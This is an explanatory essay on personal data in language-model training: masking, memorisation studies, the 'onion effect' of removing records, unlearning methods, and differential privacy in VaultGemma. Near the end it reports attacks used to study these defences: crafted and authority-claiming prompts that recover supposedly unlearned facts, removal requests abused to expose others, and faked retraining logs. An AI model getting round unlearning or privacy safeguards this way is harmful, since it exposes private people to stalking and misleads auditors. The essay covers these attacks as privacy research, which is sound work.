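Better detectors would have caught some of what Hong and colleagues found. But in *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, a response to Germany's federal data protection authority, privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines argues that a developer would have to define personal data in terms a computer can apply, and that the necessary information is often not in the corpus. A telephone number may belong to a public office or a private individual. A description of a woman's appearance and daily routine may come from a short story or from people who are harassing her. The words could be identical in both cases, so no detector that sees only the text could tell them apart.

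Desfontaines thinks that removing everything that might be personal from the training data would badly damage the model and still miss many cases. It would also remove information that people legitimately want, such as a politician's age or the name of someone charged with a crime. He sees no clear line between public figures and everyone else.

A filter can still be useful if it is incomplete. One with 95 per cent recall would remove 95 million of the 100 million private numbers in the earlier example. Hong and colleagues argue that because many developers train on the same collection, fixing it once may do more good than dealing with every model separately. Desfontaines accepts part of this and recommends removing duplicates and choosing data more carefully, but he objects to treating the resulting model as anonymous. He points out that failing to protect even 0.01 per cent of the people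 in a web-scale corpus could put half a million at risk, and that the harm may fall mostly on people who are already vulnerable.

An early study of leakage supports both sides. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) concluded that masking reduces leakage but does not prevent it. They used GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model, which they trained further on court cases, company e-mails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They cited detectors for medical records that found 97 per cent of names but only 80 per cent of care-unit numbers. They also noted that no publicly available detector would mask a description of someone's appearance, which is close to Desfontaines's example.

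Masking also made the models worse at predicting new text, by about as much as differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one example. Lukas and colleagues used a strict form of masking that replaced every item with the same placeholder. Replacing each name with a consistent pseudonym would preserve more of the meaning but would also let a reader collect everything in the corpus about one person.

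Their measurements could miss leaks, a weakness of most studies of this kind. Nobody had a complete list of the personal details in the training text, so they used detectors to identify leaks. If a detector overlooks a detail, masking leaves it in the corpus, and a test that uses the same detector doesn't count it when the model repeats it. Hong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by checking images by eye, but they checked only images that their software had already flagged.

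Borkar and colleagues showed in 2025 that removing some people's details can cause a model to reveal details of others that it had not revealed before. Closer to Desfontaines's point, Wen and Li found that models could still identify most of the interviewees they had been able to identify before the names were masked. The models were reading the interviews in a prompt, but a training corpus masked in the same way would also keep the clues other than names.

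The evidence suggests that masking works well for e-mail addresses, which have a fixed format and which a model rarely needs. It could work similarly for telephone numbers if developers looked for them, though this would produce more false matches. It works poorly for biographical details, which rarely follow a pattern and are often the reason for including a page.

Desfontaines suggests instead that when people ask a developer to erase their data, the developer should search the corpus for them, tell them which websites they appear on so that they can approach those sites, and filter out their data before training the next model. A search is feasible even in a very large corpus, but the developer would again have to tell the two Joan Pruitts apart, and a newspaper article about a planning dispute is unlikely to give a date of birth.

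## What models memorise about people, and how removing one person affects others

Masking and opt-outs leave some personal details in any large training corpus, and a model memorises only a fraction of them. Which details it memorises depends partly on who else is in the corpus. Removing one person's details may therefore change what the model reveals about someone else, which doesn't happen when a publisher deletes a row from a directory.

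### Evidence that models repeat personal details

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others recovered hundreds of training passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2. Some were rare or sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, a commercial product.

Newer studies look at what models have learned about particular people. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models on facts about 200 people. Staufer compared the probability of a true sentence, such as one giving a person's occupation, with that of the same sentence containing other people's occupations. The score adjusts for answers that would be likely for anyone. By this measure, larger models had learned more, and models had learned more about people with a bigger web presence. In the authorship tests by Desai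 and colleagues, 2026 models similarly recognised familiar writers far more often than obscure ones.

Researchers know less about what models have learned about ordinary people. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) audits eight models and presents a tool that lets people check what a model links to their name. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) gives interim results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model predicted 11 of 50 features of everyday people with at least 60 per cent accuracy. It may predict a feature correctly without having memorised anything about the person, because a name alone often suggests someone's sex or nationality.

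The same doubt applies to e-mail addresses. If a prompt mentions Ruth Abney and her club's website, a model can guess her address by combining "ruth.abney" with the site's name, without having memorised it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried to separate memory from such guesses. They tested three older multilingual models whose training corpus is public, using web pages in 32 languages. The largest model reproduced 1.08 per cent of the e-mail addresses and 0.23 per cent of the telephone numbers when given the text that preceded them in the corpus.

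The prompt already contained 90 per cent of the address on average when the model got it right, compared with 50 per cent when the model got it wrong. For telephone numbers, the figures were 85 and 18 per cent. The prompt often included a fax number that differed from the correct telephone number by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues excluded prompts that contained much of the answer, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language.

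Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for this view in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, though they interpret their results differently. They tested whether models could complete names in a German hospital's private discharge summaries. Google's Gemma 3 12B got 51 names right before it had trained on the summaries and 40 afterwards. It can hardly have memorised the first 51 from private records it had never seen. It probably worked them out from the surrounding text or guessed common names.

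These results show that some earlier studies overstated how much models memorise, but they are less reassuring about privacy. A stranger who gets Abney's address from a model can write to her whether the model memorised the address or guessed it. Even a very low rate of disclosure can affect many people. If a corpus contains 100 million private telephone numbers and a model reveals one in every 100,000, it reveals the numbers of 1,000 people.

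### Repetition, size and distinctiveness

Web pages that appear many times may also be simpler or more formulaic than others, so it is hard to tell from an ordinary corpus whether repetition causes memorisation. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by adding invented biographies to a corpus and training models on it from scratch. Each biography gave nine details about a person, such as a birthday and a university. The researchers chose at random how many times each biography appeared, from zero to 256.

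A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography, could almost always supply a missing detail if the tester provided most of the others. It did much worse when given only the name. Results for some kinds of detail, including e-mail addresses and occupations, also differed from the rest, so a model might memorise one fact from a page but not another.

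The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens, which suggests that the effect depends on the copies' share of the corpus. Models with 8 billion weights needed fewer copies than models with 1 billion. If all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten them by the end, but if they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout.

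Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. The larger model was better at answering from the name alone when trained on many reworded versions than when trained on exact copies. The swimming club's contact page and newsletter article both survive the removal of near-duplicates, so together they may teach a model to connect Abney's name with her number in new contexts.

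Repetition explained much less in the hospital records. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, specialised collection. The number of times a name appeared accounted for less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often they extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. This is probably because the model did not have to predict these names during fine-tuning, as they appeared only in the text it was given before another task, such as writing a follow-up plan.

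A model can also memorise text that it has rarely seen. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* finds that, among the passages Pythia memorises, the rest of training counteracts the rare ones less strongly than the frequent ones, so Pythia can retain the rare ones after few repetitions.

Distinctive records are particularly at risk of being memorised. A model can predict most of an ordinary sentence from general patterns, so training on one more example changes the model little. To predict an unusual sentence, it has to learn something specific to that sentence. Whether a record is unusual depends on the other records in the training data, so *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, describes memorisation of a record as relative to those other records.

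### Addresses that surface later

Borkar and colleagues tested whether training on one person's details affects what a model reveals about another. They took e-mail addresses from a federal regulator's public release of messages from Enron, a bankrupt American energy company. They inserted each address exactly once into WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. After checking that the original models did not produce the addresses, they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights), Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B on the combined text.

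They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of training. To test each copy, they gave it 25,000 short prompts taken at random from the web and searched its output for addresses from the training text. They sorted the results into four kinds:

| Kind of memorisation | What the tests show |
|---|---|
| Immediate | The model produces an address in the first test after training on it |
| Retained | It still produces that address in the next test |
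| Forgotten | It no longer produces an address that it produced before |
| Assisted | It fails to produce an address at first, but does so later, after training on other text |

Models forget, and many addresses disappeared between tests, but others first surfaced long after the model had trained on them. These assisted cases made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses. Late in training with GPT-2-XL, they were on average three times as common as immediate ones.

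In assisted cases, the text a model trained on after an address affected whether the address later surfaced. The researchers took four of the addresses and repeated the training between the point where the model first trained on each one and the point where it surfaced, using different text each of the seven times. The addresses surfaced in only about 36 per cent of the attempts, whereas they would have surfaced regardless of the text if they had simply been slow to appear.

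They then looked for what that text had in common with the addresses. They had found 177 assisted cases across five full runs. For each case, they deleted any text containing the names in the address from the stretch of training just before the address surfaced, then ran that stretch again. Only 10 of the 177 addresses still appeared.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model trains on these three addresses, in this order:

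- ruth.abney@example.org
- ruth.abbott@example.org
- ruth.abrams@example.org

All three addresses begin with "ruth.ab" and end with "@example.org", so training on any of them makes the model more likely to produce those parts. A model trained on only the first address may still be more likely to follow "ruth" with a common surname such as Smith. Training on both Abbott's and Abrams's addresses can make "ab" more likely than those surnames. The model then has to learn only the letters "ney" from Abney's own entry to produce her address.

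Borkar and colleagues could usually predict which of several addresses with the same first name the model would output. They relied most on how many pairs of neighbouring tokens an address shared with the text the model had just trained on. About 94 per cent of the addresses they selected were assisted cases, and they identified 87 per cent of all such cases.

### Adding people to the training data

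Developers often retrain a model after collecting more data, for instance when new users agree to share theirs. To simulate this, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten separate models. They trained the first on a tenth of the addresses, the second on that tenth plus another, and so on up to the full set.

With random sampling, the researchers extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half the set and 283 from the model trained on all of it. Doubling the number of people multiplied the number exposed by about five. The increase was smaller with greedy decoding.

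The added addresses accounted for only part of this rise. Extraction of addresses from the first tenth rose by as much as 7.5 times once the researchers added the rest, even though those first entries had not changed. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller set and a larger one that included it, the researchers extracted more of the smaller set's addresses from the model trained on the larger set.

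Some of the increase may come from chance matches. A model trained on more addresses probably writes addresses more often, and many of Enron's follow the same pattern of first name, last name and company, so more of the model's guesses would match real ones. Luo and colleagues' criticism applies here too, although the prompts in this experiment were unrelated to the people concerned and so did not supply their names.

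### Removing people from the training data

The same researchers then tested what happens when people leave. They used exact removal, deleting addresses from the training text and fine-tuning the original model again without them. The procedure had three steps:

1. Test the fine-tuned model with the 25,000 prompts and list every address it produces.
2. Delete those addresses from the training text and fine-tune the original model on what remains.
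3. Test the new model with the same prompts, and repeat until no addresses appear.

After the first removal, the addresses of the people removed no longer appeared, but the new model produced addresses that the first model had not revealed. Removing those addresses exposed more, and the tests found none only after four rounds. Even then, the result held only for those prompts and for greedy decoding. In other tests, random sampling extracted up to 800 times as many addresses as greedy decoding.

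The example above shows why greedy decoding could produce these layers. Suppose a model has written "ruth.ab" and assigns these probabilities to the next letters:

| Next letters | All three addresses in training | Abbott removed |
|---|---|---|
| bott | 50% | 0% |
| ney | 35% | 70% |
| rams | 15% | 30% |

With greedy decoding, the first model always produces Abbott's address. If Abbott opts out and the other two keep their relative probabilities, the new model always produces Abney's.

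The newly exposed addresses in the experiment do seem to have been the next most likely to leak. Borkar and colleagues checked the probability the first model had assigned to each address. Addresses that surfaced in later rounds had probabilities similar to those of the addresses it had already revealed, while those that never surfaced were less probable.

Retraining never gives exactly the same model, so some changes could be due to chance. To check this, the researchers trained five more models without removing anything. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a removal revealed more new addresses than the models trained without one. This was also true when the researchers removed a random tenth of the addresses instead of the exposed ones.

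Removal can also protect the people who remain. Abbott's address made "ruth.ab" more likely, and without it the model might write "ruth.smith" and reveal neither woman. Read in reverse, the experiment with ten models suggests that training on fewer addresses usually made the remaining ones safer as a group, at least under random sampling. The two findings are compatible, because a removal can lower the total number of people exposed while exposing particular people who were safe before, possibly including Abney.

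Deleting a row from the telephone company's file has no such effect. If Carl Dorsey leaves, the records for Abney and Pruitt stay the same, and every search for them returns the same answer. One person's request can affect another in a database when a matching rule links them, as when California's platform matches a telephone number that a mother and daughter share, but the operator can read and change that rule. A developer has no such rule to inspect in a model's weights, and can discover how removing one person affects others only by testing the new model.

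### The onion effect in image models

This pattern had already appeared in a different kind of model. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) studied models that sort small pictures into categories such as ships and frogs. Since these models don't produce text, the researchers used membership inference, a test for whether a particular picture was in the training data. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of a set of 50,000 pictures and ranked the pictures by how easily the test could detect them.

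At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 pictures outside the training data, the test recognised 1.5 per cent of the training pictures. Leaving the 5,000 most exposed pictures out of the count lowered this to 0.1 per cent, so deleting them should have made the rest about 15 times safer. But when the researchers deleted them and trained new models, the test recognised 0.6 per cent of the remaining pictures, because pictures that had been safe had become the new outliers.

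Carlini and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including measurement noise and the smaller size of the new dataset. They also tested whether deleting pictures might free up room in the model to memorise others, by replacing the deleted pictures with 5,000 unrelated and wrongly labelled ones. This did not restore the protection.

The protection came from similar pictures. The researchers looked at ten pictures whose exposure had risen sharply. Deleting just 25 carefully chosen pictures for each one caused more than half the increase that deleting all 5,000 had caused. The researchers warn that someone could abuse this by requesting the removal of the records that shield a particular person.

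Deleting 5,000 pictures at random made almost no difference, unlike in the language-model experiment. But Carlini and colleagues measured the test's average success across all the remaining pictures, which could stay the same while some pictures became safer and others more exposed. Borkar and colleagues instead counted individual addresses that newly appeared.

### How far the result reaches

Memorisation is more likely in Borkar and colleagues' setting than in a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning comes at the end of training and uses relatively little text, so each address makes up a larger share of the text than it would among trillions of tokens. In Hubble, both late exposure and a larger share increased memorisation. The experiment is closer to fine-tuning a model on a company's customer correspondence than to training a chatbot on the web.

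The models were also small. The researchers ran their main experiments on GPT-2-XL, from 2019, and also found assisted memorisation in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B. It was less common in the smaller versions of GPT-2, so it may not become rarer as models grow, but nobody appears to have repeated the removal experiment on a current frontier model.

E-mail addresses may be especially prone to these effects because they combine common first names, surnames and company names. Telephone numbers share area codes, but the remaining digits usually have no pattern that another person's number could reinforce. Borkar and colleagues expect their methods to extend to other personal details, but they tested only e-mail addresses. Hubble found that different kinds of inserted text, such as biographies and book passages, had little effect on each other. This fits the idea that the effect depends on how similar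 the texts are, but Hubble did not test whether one biography affected another.

Later studies support parts of the result. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models before and after five kinds of unlearning. After unlearning, membership inference became more accurate for the remaining data. An attack that compared the two versions of the model did better still, by up to 12 per cent. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also found that access to both versions puts the remaining data at risk. This matters for open-weight models because people can keep the old version after the developer releases a new one.

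The closest study, *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used the same Enron messages and found that the effect on other people could be in either direction. It fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on personal details from the messages, then applied 19 unlearning methods to a fifth of them. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 14.5 per cent of direct questions about the details.

| Correct answers after unlearning | Details chosen for removal | Other people's details |
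|---|---|---|
| Method that made the true answers less likely | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Method that trained the model on random substitutes | 40.7% | 38.9% |

The first method suppressed details that nobody had asked to remove, and the second made such details much easier to obtain. With both methods, these details changed almost as much as the ones chosen for removal.

Chen and colleagues also examined why the model suppressed some other details and not others. A person's place in Enron's email network had almost no bearing on this. The best predictor was whether training on the removed detail and training on the other detail would shift the model's weights in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.73 for one method. A developer could calculate this for details it knows about, but could not predict whom a removal would affect from records of who contacts whom.

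Because of these effects, a privacy test applies only to the model and data the developer tested. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) notes that a reassuring result may no longer hold once the data change, and every batch of opt-outs changes the data. After each retraining, a developer would have to repeat the test for everyone who remains, including people whose details had not appeared before. The paper also describes a proposal to keep the most exposed records but give them less weight, and to add random noise to every training step. This clearly reduced the risk on one benchmark, though its designers measured the improvement with the same attack they had used to choose the records.

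## Erasing a person from a trained model

Suppose a local newspaper article about a planning dispute quoted "Joan Pruitt of 27 Mill Lane". A language model trained on several copies of the article now gives that address to anyone who asks where she lives, and Pruitt asks the developer to erase it. A telephone company would only have to delete her record from its database. The developer could train a new model without the article, retrain part of the model if it had planned for this from the start, or adjust the existing weights until the address stops appearing.

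### Retraining without the article

To retrain, the developer searches the corpus for Pruitt's address, deletes the text it finds, and trains a new model from scratch. The deleted text can't have affected the new model's weights, so researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" and judge quicker methods by how closely their results match.

Two training runs on the same corpus produce different models because the weights start at random values and the text arrives in random order. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines unlearning in terms of probability. Training with an article and then unlearning it must be exactly as likely to produce any given model as training without it.

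Retraining throws away all the computation that went into the first model. BigCode used 320,256 GPU-hours to train the base version of StarCoder, a small model by current standards. Before training, 44 people opted out. If they had asked afterwards and BigCode had retrained separately for each, it would have needed about 14 million GPU-hours. Developers can handle many requests in one retraining run, as Bogen and colleagues suggest, but then the first person to ask has to wait for the rest. California's general privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 with an extension.

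The new model may still give out Pruitt's address. A search for "27 Mill Lane" misses a page that says "27 Mill Ln". Her daughter, also named Joan Pruitt, may have her own page with the same address. The daughter hasn't asked for any deletion, so the developer has no reason to delete her page, and the new model can learn from it that Joan Pruitt lives at 27 Mill Lane. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with photographs, where a developer must decide whether a request covers family pictures or ones with the person in the background.

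Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that perfect retraining removes only what the deleted text added:

effect of the article = chance of the right answer with it − chance without it

If the model gives the address 81 per cent of the time, retraining it without the article might lower that only to 60 per cent, because the daughter's page would still be in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of removal "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole subject or behaviour, including examples that nobody listed, and they class privacy requests as untraining. Untraining suits someone who objects to the use of her page, but it would do little for Pruitt, who wants to keep strangers from finding her house.

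Retraining can also expose other people's data. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show that for some tasks, an attacker could reconstruct almost an entire dataset just by making deletion requests to an operator who retrains perfectly.

### Training in separable parts

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper way to get the same guarantee, which they call SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated". It works as follows:

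1. The developer divides the training data at random into shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. It adds each shard's data in slices, and saves a copy of the weights before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a question, it combines the models' predictions by a vote or an average.
5. To delete an example, it finds the shard that contains it, goes back to the copy saved before that slice, and retrains from there.

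With 20 shards, one request affects only a twentieth of the data. Slicing can reduce retraining further, depending on where the example is. With four slices, the developer trains on the first slice, then the first two, then three, then all four, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of work. The developer repeats four units if Pruitt's article is in the last slice, all ten if it is in the first, and 7.5 on average.

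The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If 44 people asked at once, their data would fall in about 18 of the 20 shards (20 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁴) ≈ 17.9), and the developer would have to retrain nearly everything. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard. They tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Task | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
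|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shoppers' purchases | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| Reading house numbers in photographs | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| Sorting ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Accuracy fell so far on ImageNet because each model was trained on only a twentieth of an already difficult dataset. Starting each one from a model trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points. However, this works only if nobody asks to be removed from the starting model's training data. For a chatbot, that data would be the large web corpus, which includes Pruitt's article.

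The researchers also suggest grouping data that people are likely to withdraw, for instance from countries with strong privacy laws, so that most requests affect the same few shards. This would help a company with user accounts more than one that trains on web pages, which may not know whom a page describes. Copies are also a problem, because if three copies of the article are assigned to shards at random, the chance that all three end up in the same one is only 1 in 400.

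A developer also has to choose SISA before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can convert an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B to it, and that such methods are very expensive at that scale in any case.

### Adjusting the existing weights

Most research therefore tries to change the finished model. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the general form. The developer prepares a forget set, here the article, and a retain set, a small sample of text whose effects it wants to keep. It then trains the model further to make this quantity as large as possible:

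average loss on the forget set − λ × average damage on the retain set

The number λ controls how strongly the method protects the model's other abilities. Raising the loss makes "27 Mill Lane" less likely after "Joan Pruitt of". But the loss has no upper limit, so without this protection the method will keep changing the weights until the model writes nonsense.

The main variants differ in how they apply that push, or replace it with something else:

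| Variant | What the extra training does |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the address and protects nothing else |
| Gradient difference | Also trains on the retain set in the ordinary way |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | Also penalises changes to the model's predictions on the retain set |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | Treats the address as a rejected answer and pushes less once it has become unlikely |
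| Refusal training | Rewards answers such as "I don't know" |
| Obfuscation | Disrupts the model's internal activity on questions about the subject |
| Editing | Trains the model to give a substitute answer |

Editing is a poor choice for a home address, because a made-up one may belong to somebody else.

Other methods add text to the prompt or alter the probabilities just before the model picks a token. Hu and colleagues observe that these methods leave the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can recover the information.

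Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should not call most of these methods unlearning. If someone asked for Pruitt's address, a model retrained without the article would probably guess one. A model that always refuses behaves differently, and its refusal may reveal that somebody asked the developer to remove her.

### How tests can mistake silence for forgetting

TOFU, a widely used test from 2024, avoids some of these problems by using invented authors. Researchers train a model on facts about all of them, make it unlearn some of the authors, and compare the result with a model that never trained on those authors. For each question, they calculate how likely the model considers the right answer relative to wrong ones, and check statistically whether the two models' scores follow the same pattern. MUSE, a later test on news articles and books, has six criteria. It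 compares privacy leakage with that of a retrained model, but on two other criteria it counts less overlap with the original text as better.

Yoon and colleagues found that several later studies used TOFU without the retrained model and counted any failure to give the right answer as success. A broken model can score very well on such a test. The China Science Daily article *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes an example from a team at Hefei University of Technology. A model altered by one existing method answered a question about where someone lived by repeating a single word. It gave the same word when the researchers showed it a photograph and asked about the person's hair colour.

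The team therefore built a test with 1,000 invented people that also scores whether answers make sense and whether the model can still describe pictures. Its method trains one set of weight changes on refusals and another on material to keep, then discards refusal changes that conflict strongly with the second set. The researchers found that this made it harder to extract the people's details while keeping answers fluent. When the first author presented the work in September 2026, people most often asked him when anyone would use it. There is little public evidence that any developer has used unlearning to answer a deletion request for a deployed chatbot.

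One reason for caution is that the information is easy to recover. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models that pass standard tests can still reveal the facts when someone changes the questions. The study used TOFU to examine six methods, four of which alter the weights. *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026) reports that deliberately crafted prompts recovered the target facts in 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of attempts on the models with altered weights, compared with 87.5 per cent on a model with no unlearning.

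Prompts that claimed special authority succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on average, and multiple-choice questions succeeded 45 to 70 per cent of the time. In seven languages other than English, only 33 of 1,116 attempts succeeded. The low rate may not be a result of unlearning, since a model trained on facts in English may answer worse in other languages anyway.

Hu and colleagues ran the test closest to Pruitt's case. They trained a model on 400 invented people, each with a year of birth, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, then applied five unlearning methods. After one of them, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But the researchers, who had full access to the weights, could still reconstruct up to 97 per cent of the postcodes from the model's probabilities.

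An ordinary chatbot user couldn't do this, because the operator doesn't release the weights. The test matters more for open-weight models and for auditors checking a developer's claim. Postcodes are also a favourable case for auditors, because they all have the same short format and there is exactly one right answer.

Erased information can return even when nobody tries to recover it. Developers commonly compress models before release by rounding their weights, often to 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning often changes the weights too little to survive this rounding. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.43 to 0.41. Both round to 0.4, so compression undoes the change. Rounding to 8 bits preserves more of the change. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent survived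 even 4-bit rounding, but it had also badly damaged the model.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 4-bit compression restored as much as 83 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Newer methods can reduce this recovery. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a model's score for reciting the removed news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8 after compression, although its score on questions about their contents rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Hu and colleagues found that compression restored very little of their invented personal data, so results for news articles and books may not apply to addresses.

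Further training can also bring back erased information, as Yoon and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because users often train them further.

### Removing data and preventing an answer

Bogen and colleagues' main objection is that people use "unlearning" for two different aims, removing the influence of certain data and preventing certain outputs, and that achieving either one does not achieve the other. Better unlearning methods would not resolve this objection.

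Even if the developer retrains without Pruitt's article, a user can still paste a planning notice into the prompt and ask which objector is Pruitt. The model can also infer things about her that no document states. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies someone's address and a few other details, then asks about that person's health. The model may answer correctly from what it has learnt about similar people, all of whom may have agreed to the use of their data.

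Their clearest evidence is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed images. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because he appears in people's holiday photographs. Developers could try to prevent this by deleting more training data, but they would soon be removing a lot of harmless material. For Pruitt, that might mean deleting every page that mentions Mill Lane, including pages about her neighbours' businesses.

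Training the model to refuse, by contrast, may leave her address in the weights. Whether that matters depends on her complaint. If she objects that the developer used her data without permission, hiding the answer does nothing about it. If she is afraid of a stalker, she needs the answer hidden, and retraining alone might leave her exposed.

Bogen and colleagues want regulators to decide which aim a law serves and then ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, without expecting perfect results. They doubt that unlearning methods will improve much soon, but they do not conclude that unlearning is useless.

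### Unlearning as measured risk reduction

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, accept much of this analysis but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They ask whether people should prefer a model that never trained on someone's data but may reveal private information about her, or one that did train on it but comes with a guarantee that it won't. They prefer the second, and would define unlearning by two limits that the developer chooses:

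- On other subjects, the model gives an acceptable answer with a probability of at least 1 − α.
- On the subject to forget, it fails to give the unwanted answer with a probability of at least β.

With β = 0.99, the model may give Pruitt's address in response to at most 1 per cent of relevant questions. A tester could check this by asking 300 such questions. If the model gave the address 1 per cent of the time, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 300 answers contained it (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Pruitt can understand this limit, and an outside auditor can test whether the model meets it without retraining anything.

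Alkhatib and colleagues add that a developer could fake the evidence of retraining. Earlier research proved that, under certain conditions, a developer could produce a training log that appears to omit someone's data but leads to exactly the same weights as training on it.

They also object to judging unlearning by how close the new weights are to those of a retrained model. When they changed the weights of five image classifiers by no more than 2 per cent, accuracy fell by between 12 and 82 per cent. This is a good argument against measuring distances between weights, but not against the definition that Bourtoule and colleagues use, because two procedures that produce the same models with the same probabilities also produce the same answers.

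A harder problem for their proposal is that the 300 test questions must resemble those people will really ask. A stalker will choose questions to get round the safeguards, and can repeat them. Even at the permitted rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of revealing the address (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate probing can break the guarantee, and think that newer statistical methods can deal with this. The Microsoft results suggest that a solution is still far off, since crafted prompts recovered most of the facts that the methods had supposedly suppressed.

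They also concede that controlling outputs may not satisfy European data protection law, which is mainly about how companies process data. They recommend separate work to stop attackers from reconstructing training data from the weights. Their view of output control is close to that of Bogen and colleagues, who think that preventing outputs is often what people care about. When a chatbot's operator keeps the weights private, lowering the chance of disclosure has some value for Pruitt, provided that the developer measures that chance with hostile prompts and does not tell her the address is gone.

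### Limiting what a model can learn about one page

A developer can instead train the model so that no single page affects it very much. Differential privacy gives this idea an exact form. Take two corpora, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra example. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

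The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities must be. δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. Researchers use the same inequality to define approximate unlearning, comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one.

At ε = 2, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. If the trained model would have a one-in-a-million chance of giving Pruitt's address in reply to a particular prompt without Pruitt's article in the corpus, then with one copy of the article the chance is at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. The limit also means that someone who starts out 50 per cent sure that the article was in the corpus could become at most about 88 per cent sure (7.4 ÷ 8.4) by studying the model.

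The limit applies to a single example, and it weakens quickly if her address appears in several. For k examples, the multiplier becomes e^(kε):

| Examples containing the address | Multiplier at ε = 2 | Upper limit on a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 55 | 0.005% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | No limit |

The allowance δ also grows, but for the values in this example it stays too small to change the table. These are worst cases, and the true chance may be far lower, but with seven examples the mathematics no longer guarantees Pruitt any protection.

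### VaultGemma

Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion weights. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Some developers apply the method only during fine-tuning, which does nothing about details the model has already memorised.

The training program treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one example and repeats four steps:

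1. It works out separately how each sequence in a batch would shift the weights.
2. It scales down any shift that exceeds a fixed limit.
3. It adds the shifts together, along with random noise.
4. It changes the weights by the average of this noisy total.

The cap keeps an unusual page from having an outsized effect, and the noise helps hide whether the page was there at all. Very large batches keep the noise from obscuring what the sequences have in common. Google used about 518,000 sequences per batch for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. The text came from the 13-trillion-token corpus used to train its earlier Gemma 2 model.

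The resulting guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It covers a single sequence, not a whole document or everything about a person. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though most sources were sampled fewer than three times, and each repeat of a sequence counts separately under the guarantee. A page about Pruitt could therefore reach the last row of the table above even if nobody else had copied it.

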